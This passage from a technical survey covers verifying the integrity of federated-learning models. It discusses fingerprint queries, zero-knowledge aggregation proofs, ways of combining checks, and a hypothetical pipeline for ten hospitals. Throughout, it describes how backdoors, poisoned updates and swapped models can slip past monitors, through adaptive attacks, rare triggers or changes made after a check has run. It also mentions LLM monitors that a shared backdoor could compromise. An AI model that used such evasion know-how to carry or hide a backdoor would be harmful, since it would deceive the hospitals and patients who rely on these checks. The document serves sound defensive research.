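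The figure of 221 is also an average over all the alterations. Fine-tuning the last layer changes only 0.24% of ordinary answers, so a verifier would need about 6,500 ordinary images to see ten changes. The same alteration changes the labels of 21% of unfiltered SDBF queries, so 13 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. Fingerprint queries are therefore most valuable for subtle alterations, provided the operator isn't trying to evade the test. This makes them a good check for accidents, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

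Against a dishonest operator, the verifier can fall back on ordinary inputs, which require more queries. It can also keep its choice of method secret and spread the queries over several accounts and days. Secrecy helps only while the operator can't recognise the method. If the operator agrees to attestation of the serving machine, the verifier doesn't need test queries.

### Using queries in a federated system

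None of these studies tested a model trained by federated learning, so we can only infer how well their results carry over. The biggest difference is that every legitimate release moves the decision boundaries, so old fingerprint queries will raise false alarms. The clients need new queries for each release, but not for each training round.

Queries for image classifiers can be created quickly. IBSF took 8.4 seconds to create one for a model with 307 million parameters, so 100 queries would take about 14 minutes. Queries for language models take longer. ESF took about five minutes per query for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it created 2,500 candidates for each model before selecting the best 500. Creating those candidates one after another would take almost nine days on the two GPUs used. That would be too slow for a federation that releases a model every week, but manageable for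 one that releases a model every quarter.

Monitoring methods that compare a model's answers with earlier ones have to collect new reference answers after each release. If the operator installs an altered model during an announced update, the verifier's new reference answers will come from that model, and later checks will find nothing wrong. During a staged rollout, the operator should state which release produced each answer.

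Clients that hold the final weights can compute the expected answers themselves instead of relying on earlier ones. They can also make their own secret fingerprint queries without a trusted third party or the operator's help. They should first confirm that their copy has the agreed digest, since queries made from an altered copy will only show that the service has the same alteration. A dishonest client could pass its queries to the operator, but the IBSF experiments suggest that this would do little damage to queries that other clients made independently. The operator could still try to recognise those queries from its knowledge of the method.

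A client with the weights doesn't need special queries. Suppose one of ten hospitals keeps the final tumour detector on its own computer, while its doctors use the central service. Each night, the hospital runs the day's scans through its own copy and compares the labels with the service's. The operator can't single out test queries because every request is a real one. With 50 scans a day, the hospital would have a 95% chance of noticing the average alteration within a day and the fine-tuned last layer within 25 days. If the service has a backdoor that the hospital's copy lacks, the comparison can expose it on the day someone submits a scan with the trigger. An attacker could avoid this by using the trigger only at hospitals that don't keep a copy.

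## Combining the checks: order, cost and remaining gaps

A hospital can't verify a served model by comparing it with its own copy if someone altered that copy before it arrived. It needs a digest to check the copy, and it needs evidence that the updates were aggregated correctly before it can rely on the digest. Even then, the model may contain a backdoor from a client's poisoned update. To cover all these cases, a federation has to decide which checks to run, in what order, and what to do when their results conflict.

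### Published systems that combine checks

Researchers have mostly tested these checks one at a time. No published study appears to have proved the aggregation, checked the released file and tested the released model's behaviour in sequence on one federated model, with attacks at every stage. The survey by Raj and colleagues treats the integrity of the global model as a separate topic and cites only seven works on it. Zhu and colleagues note that existing client-side defences mainly target poisoning by other clients during training, whereas their attack comes from the server at deployment.

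The systems that combine checks focus on training. *CrowdGuard* sends each client's model to protected environments on other clients' machines, where software runs it on local data and looks for unusual outputs in the hidden layers. This combines protected execution with a behavioural test, but it tests the clients' models before aggregation, not the released model. *zkFL-Health* (2025) combines a protected environment for the aggregator with a zero-knowledge proof and a shared ledger for hospitals. The proof shows that the aggregator correctly combined the updates the hospitals had committed to, but not that those updates were sound.

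*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes that allied armed forces use language models to monitor their deployed shared language model for anomalies. Software would deal with minor threats automatically and pass serious ones to experts. The paper reports no experiments on this design, so nobody knows how often the monitors would be right. If the allies built the monitors from the same shared model, a backdoor in it could also affect the monitors.

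### CustodianFL: a quick check that triggers a closer one

CustodianFL is the most fully tested combination of a check that takes little computation, a more thorough check and a proof. Han, Wu and colleagues presented it in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* at a workshop in February 2026. CustodianFL looks for malicious clients and lets the clients verify that the server ran the search.

In every round, the server first compares each client's model with the last global model and with the model the same client sent in the previous round. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. If any similarity is below a threshold, the server starts the second stage. It measures the distance of each client's model $w_i$ from the last global model $w_g$, calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances,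 and removes every client for which

$$\lVert w_i - w_g \rVert_2 > \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

The server averages the remaining models. If the first stage finds nothing, the server averages every client's model, so the second stage can't harm honest clients in that round.

With ten clients, four of them malicious, and a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first stage correctly judged whether an attack was under way in at least 93% of rounds for every attack and model tested. This figure mixes missed attacks with false alarms, so it can't show how common either was.

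For the second stage, Han and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3 and got the best results with 0.5. Larger values can miss attackers because the attackers themselves raise the mean and standard deviation used to set the limit. Suppose six honest hospitals are at a distance of 1 and four malicious ones at a distance of 3. The mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.03. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 2.3 and the server removes all four attackers. With $\lambda = 3$, the limit is 4.9 and it removes nobody. In a group of ten, no client can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the statistical "3σ rule" on which the second stage is based could never remove anyone.

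A low limit can exclude honest hospitals. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so a false alarm in the first stage could remove three of ten honest hospitals from the round.

Han and colleagues also tested attacks that plant backdoors, and the global model stayed nearly as accurate as it was without an attack. This is weak evidence that the backdoors failed, since a good backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, and they don't report how often the backdoors still worked.

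The server then proves in zero knowledge that it ran both stages correctly. On a machine with 16 processor cores, the proof took 33 seconds for a small image classifier and 96 and 100 seconds for two other models. The proof is 128 bytes, and clients can verify it in 3 milliseconds. If both stages ran in each of 200 rounds, generating the proofs at 100 seconds per round would take about five and a half hours.

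These times are short because the server checks only the second-to-last layer. In the small classifier, this layer has 7,936 of the 1.2 million weights, or 0.7%. A client that manipulates other layers and leaves this one looking normal could pass. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, assumed that attackers don't adapt to the defence. The 2026 version includes a variant for attackers who do, but that variant uses all the weights, so the published proof times don't apply to it. Clients would also need separate evidence that the server averaged the remaining models correctly across every layer.

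### A proof that covers the filter and the average

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues close this last gap in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026). They note that few earlier works address both malicious clients and a dishonest aggregator, and that three systems that do don't verify the decisions about whom to exclude.

In one protocol, each client publishes commitments to its update on an append-only bulletin board. The aggregator computes the mean of all the updates, measures each one's cosine similarity to that mean, drops those below a public threshold and averages the rest. It also proves that it carried out each step correctly. Anyone can check that the proof covers every valid submission made before the deadline, so the aggregator can't secretly omit one. The proof doesn't reveal which clients the filter rejected, or how many, because attackers could use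 that information to stay just above the threshold.

The need for a proof limited the choice of filter. Sorting and clustering take a lot of computation to prove, so the researchers replaced their earlier filter, FLAegis, with one that needs little more than sums, products and comparisons. Under six kinds of attack on three datasets, the provable filter lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without attackers, about one point more than the 1.8 lost by FLAegis.

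For 100 clients and a model with a million weights, the aggregator would need an estimated two and a half minutes to create the proof, and a verifier would need about one and a half minutes to check it. With 1,000 clients, the estimates rise to 30 and 14 minutes. Checking that each client submitted its update in the right format would add almost three minutes of verification for 100 clients and 28 minutes for 1,000.

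"End-to-end" in the title covers the path from committed updates to the average. The experiments focused mainly on attacks that make the model worse, so they provide little evidence about backdoors. As in CustodianFL, the aggregator must see every update in readable form, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. Neither system tests the finished model or tracks its delivery to the user.

### Alarm on either check, or only on both

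Anyone who runs two checks needs a rule for combining their results. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose check 1 detects 90% of altered releases and flags 5% of honest ones, check 2 detects 80% and flags 2%, and one release in 1,000 is altered. If the two checks make their errors independently, raising an alarm when either one responds gives

$$D = 1-(1-0.90)(1-0.80) = 0.98, \qquad F = 1-(1-0.05)(1-0.02) = 0.069$$

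where $D$ is the share of altered releases detected and $F$ is the false alarm rate. Requiring both checks to respond gives $D = 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$ and $F = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. The share of alarms that are real also depends on $\pi$, the share of releases that are altered:

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies these formulas to 100,000 releases, of which 100 are altered.

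| Rule | Altered releases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Check 2 alone | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| Alarm on either | 98 | 6,893 | 1.4% |
| Alarm only on both | 72 | 100 | 42% |

Most alarms are false under every rule because legitimate releases outnumber altered ones by 999 to 1. Requiring both checks to flag a release makes an alarm much more likely to be correct, but it lets 28 altered releases through instead of 2.

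Whether to raise an alarm when either check flags a change, or only when both do, depends on how often the checks are run. A consortium that publishes four releases a year and raises an alarm on either check can expect a false alarm about every three and a half years, which it can easily investigate. With the same rule, checking 800 training rounds a year would produce 55 false alarms. Requiring both checks to flag a change would reduce that to about one a year.

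CustodianFL's server removes a client only if the first stage raises an alarm and the second confirms it. Running checks in sequence also saves work. Suppose check 1 takes a second and flags about 5% of releases, and check 2 takes an expert an hour. If the expert examines only the flagged releases, the average time is about three minutes per release. In the opposite order, it is an hour. However, the second check can't catch a change that the first one misses, because it runs only on flagged releases.

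Exact checks don't involve this trade-off. A digest mismatch should always stop the release, even if no statistical check confirms it.

### When both checks miss the same change

The figure of 98% depends on independence. Of every 100 altered releases, check 1 misses ten and check 2 misses twenty. If all ten that check 1 misses are among the twenty that check 2 misses, the two together detect 90, no more than check 1 alone. If the missed releases don't overlap at all, they detect all 100. In general, for detection rates $d_1$ and $d_2$,

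$$\max(d_1, d_2) \le D_{\text{either}} \le \min(1,\, d_1+d_2)$$

False alarms can also coincide. When a new hospital with different patients joins, the weights may change more than usual and the error rates may shift, triggering both a norm check and a behavioural test. If every false alarm from check 2 coincided with one from check 1, a rule requiring alarms from both would flag 2% of legitimate releases instead of 0.1%, and only about 3.5% of alarms would be real.

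Even a 100% detection rate in a trial doesn't guarantee much against a careful attacker. The rate is an average over the alterations chosen for the trial, and the attacker needs only one that passes. An attacker who knows that the hospitals measure the size of the change and the accuracy on ordinary scans can look for a backdoor that keeps both within the normal range. If they find one, both checks will miss it every time.

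In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for backdoors planted by clients. Some defences limit or reject updates that deviate strongly from the others, so they work best against large deviations. Others retrain the model on clean data to remove a backdoor, which works best if the backdoor changed the weights only slightly. An attacker who faces only one type of defence can choose a deviation of the size which that type handles badly, and adding more defences of the same type doesn't help. In the experiments, an attacker who knew the rules and the honest updates defeated each of seven defences using at most four malicious clients out of 20. Three combinations that paired the two types withstood every attack tested. It remains a conjecture that such a pair can cover every size of deviation.

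A hospital could use the same pairing by rejecting unusually large changes and then retraining its copy on its own data. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 100 steps of retraining cut one backdoor's success rate to 8%. But Fenaux and colleagues assumed an honest aggregator, so their results don't show how the pairing would perform against a dishonest one.

### A pipeline for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals train a tumour detector with a million weights. They release a new version four times a year, each after 200 rounds of training. Doctors use the detector through a central service, and every hospital also keeps a copy. The example is hypothetical, but several of the costs come from studies described earlier.

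Such a consortium needs someone to decide who may take part. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), a licensing board, health ministry or governing body verifies each hospital and issues it a digital credential. A registry on a shared ledger admits updates only from authorised hospitals and stores a digest of each one, so the data stored per update doesn't grow with the model. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) built access rules and cryptographic records into the training software for a consortium with institutions in four countries. They consider most existing frameworks proofs of concept that can't enforce such rules well enough for clinical use. In the example, a governing body issues the credentials, and a platform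 such as FL-Net supplies the reviewed programs.

| Step | Who runs it | Cost | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify each round's total and compute the expected model | Every hospital | About 3 seconds per round, or 10 minutes per release | Repeat the round |
| 2. Repeat the conversion for the service | Two hospitals | One run of the conversion tool each | Withhold the release |
| 3. Compare the last change with recent rounds | Two hospitals | 80 MB of storage for 20 earlier models | Investigate before release |
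| 4. Test the converted model class by class | Every hospital | One run over 1,000 labelled scans | Two alarms stop the release |
| 5. Sign the release and log its digest | At least eight hospitals | Seconds, plus staff time | No release |
| 6. Check digest, signatures and round number | Service operator and every hospital, at each start | Less than 0.1 seconds | The model doesn't start |
| 7. Compare the service's answers with a local copy | Every hospital, each night | 50 extra runs of the model | Doctors stop using the service |

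The first step uses the additive tags described earlier, which work alongside secure aggregation. The hospitals could use Lesaignoux and colleagues' provable filter instead, but the aggregator would then see their individual updates. The consortium therefore has to choose between privacy and protection from poisoned updates before training starts.

The exact checks come first because they take little computation, and because testing the behaviour of a file with the wrong digest would waste time. The behavioural test has to come after the conversion. If the hospitals tested the original weights and someone then added a backdoor while compressing them, the test would not have covered the deployed model. For the same reason, the hospitals sign only after testing, and the service checks that it is loading exactly the file they signed.

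Step 3 needs only two hospitals. All ten would compare the same models and get the same result, so the second is there only in case the first is dishonest or makes a mistake. In step 4, each hospital uses its own patients' scans, so results can differ. If each hospital's test wrongly flags 2% of honest releases, independently of the others, stopping a release after one alarm would block 18% of honest releases. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 1.6%. An altered model that each hospital has only a 50% chance of noticing would still be stopped 99% of the time. Requiring two alarms also prevents one dishonest hospital from blocking a release on its own.

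All ten tests will still miss a backdoor if its trigger appears in none of the hospitals' scans. Adding ten more hospitals with similar scans would not help.

If step 3 flags any change larger than each of the last 20, it raises a false alarm for about 5% of legitimate releases. With this rule, steps 3 and 4 together raise roughly one false alarm every four years. Computing time costs little compared with keeping 1,000 reliably labelled scans at every hospital and having someone available to investigate alarms.

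### After an alarm

The first response to any alarm before release should be to keep the previous release in use and save the suspicious file, the logs and the test results. Deleting the file or immediately restarting the server could destroy evidence. The previous release isn't always safe, though. If the investigation suggests an attacker had access for months, the hospitals need to go back to the last release whose records they can fully verify, or have doctors read scans without the model.

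The response to a failed check depends on which check failed. A wrong digest at one hospital may only mean a damaged download, so its staff download the file again and compare the digest with the log. If the digest is still wrong, the delivery path needs investigating. If all ten hospitals find the same mismatch, the fault probably lies with the aggregator or the conversion. An invalid tag may also have an innocent cause, such as a dropped connection. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) handles clients that disappear during verification by sending the data again. If the tag is still invalid after that, the hospitals should reject the total.

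Investigators should test a statistical alarm with another check that fails for different reasons. In the two-check example, an alarm on either check meant a 1.4% chance that the release had been altered. If a third, independent check detects 90% of altered releases and flags 1% of unaltered ones, an alarm from it would raise that chance to 56%. The investigators should also look for a legitimate explanation, such as a new hospital or a planned change to the learning rate. They should write down any explanation they accept, so that nobody can reuse it to dismiss every later alarm.

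If the investigation points to a client, an audit log can help identify which one. Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026) showed this in *RollupFL* with 50 simulated clients and a small model for handwritten digits. A round took about 44 milliseconds without a log, 50 with a simple log on the server, and 135 with signed entries on a blockchain. When 30% of clients were malicious, the auditor identified 65% of them from the simple log and 95% from the blockchain.

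The audit detected 92% of malicious updates, up from 58%. It isn't clear why a blockchain would improve detection, because a malicious client can put a valid signature on a poisoned update. The auditor reads the log only after training, so the audit supports an investigation but doesn't prevent the attack. A consortium that uses secure aggregation would have only sealed records of the updates and would need the hospitals' help to open them.

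If an alarm occurs while the model is in use, doctors may already have acted on wrong answers. Suppose the nightly comparison shows that someone changed the last layer of the served model 25 days ago. With 50 scans a day at each of ten hospitals, the service has assessed 12,500 scans since then. The hospitals can run these scans through a verified copy of the model and have doctors reread only those whose labels differ. At the 0.24% rate that Hoque and colleagues measured for this kind of alteration, doctors would need to reread about 30 scans.

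The person who clears an alarm shouldn't work for the organisation that caused it. If the aggregator's operator can declare a failed check harmless, a dishonest operator can bypass every step in the pipeline. The consortium could require the same eight signatures to override an alarm as to publish a release.

### Which checks detect which changes

The next table shows what each type of check can detect. "Yes" means the check detects the change as long as its reference is correct and nobody has tampered with the check. "Partly" means it detects only large or clumsy changes. The file check includes a shared log and a repeated conversion, and the aggregation proof includes comparing the proven result with the release.

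| Change | File check | Aggregation proof | Comparison with earlier rounds | Tests on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server announces a false average | | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The server adds a backdoor to the final model | | Yes | Partly | |
| A poisoned update passes the agreed rules | | | Partly | Partly |
| Someone adds a backdoor during conversion | Yes | | | |
| Someone replaces the file in storage or transit | Yes | | Partly | Partly |
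| The server sends one hospital a different model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A client receives an old release | Yes | | Partly | Partly |
| Malware or a hardware fault changes the loaded weights | | | | Partly |
| The operator of a service substitutes another model | | | | Partly |

The triggers that Qin and colleagues plant don't fit neatly into a column, because they test only whether the server included a client's update, not whether anyone else planted a trigger.

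The top three cells in the file column are empty because the server can sign a bad model as easily as a good one. Most of the lower cells in the proof column are empty because the proof covers nothing after the averaging step. Every row has an entry in at least one column, but only six of the nine rows have a "Yes". Four kinds of problem can defeat even a full set of checks.

If a poisoned update satisfies the rules, a proof of correct computation still certifies the resulting model, even though it contains a backdoor. *zkFL-Health* describes all accepted changes to the model as provably correct, but this is true only of the arithmetic. Credentials stop one attacker from posing as fifty hospitals, but they can't stop a real hospital from mislabelling its scans. Evidence that each client trained as prescribed, such as the spot checks of Su and colleagues, doesn't help either, because a client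 can follow the procedure exactly on poisoned data.

**Rare triggers.** If a backdoor responds to a natural feature found in one scan in 100,000, and the ten hospitals test 1,000 scans each, there is only a 10% chance that any of those scans contains the feature. Testing more scans raises that chance, but if the trigger is an artificial pattern that never occurs in real scans, the chance stays at zero. The cells for backdoors in the last column are therefore empty. Comparisons with earlier rounds help only if planting the backdoor changed the weights noticeably.

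**Changes after the last check.** A digest computed when the model starts can't detect later changes. The nightly comparison covers some of this gap, because it uses the answers that the service gave during the day. If an intruder replaces the model for one hour and the replacement changes 7.1% of answers, a hospital that submits six scans in that hour has a 36% chance of seeing at least one different label. If all ten hospitals submit six scans each, the chance that at least one label differs is about 99%. But an intruder who switches models for a single chosen patient affects only one scan, and a hospital that doesn't compare every scan may never notice. Attestation of the serving machine and repeated checks of the weights in memory shorten the gap, but neither removes it.

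Some checks depend on a secret, so they fail if a verifier is compromised. In the earlier example with tags, a single client that reveals the secret multiplier lets the server forge a tag that every hospital accepts. Liao and colleagues warn of this weakness in existing schemes and propose a check based on inner products whose supporting information doesn't have to stay secret from the server. Bottoni and colleagues solve the same problem with public verification keys.

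Even without secrets, the hospitals depend on the program that does the checking. If all ten install the same verification program and an attacker alters its next update, all ten checks can report that a false release is genuine. The consortium can reduce this risk by having at least two hospitals use programs written by different teams and run them on machines that the aggregator's operator doesn't manage. If the two programs compute different digests for the same release, at least one is faulty, and the hospitals can find out which by computing the digest with a third.
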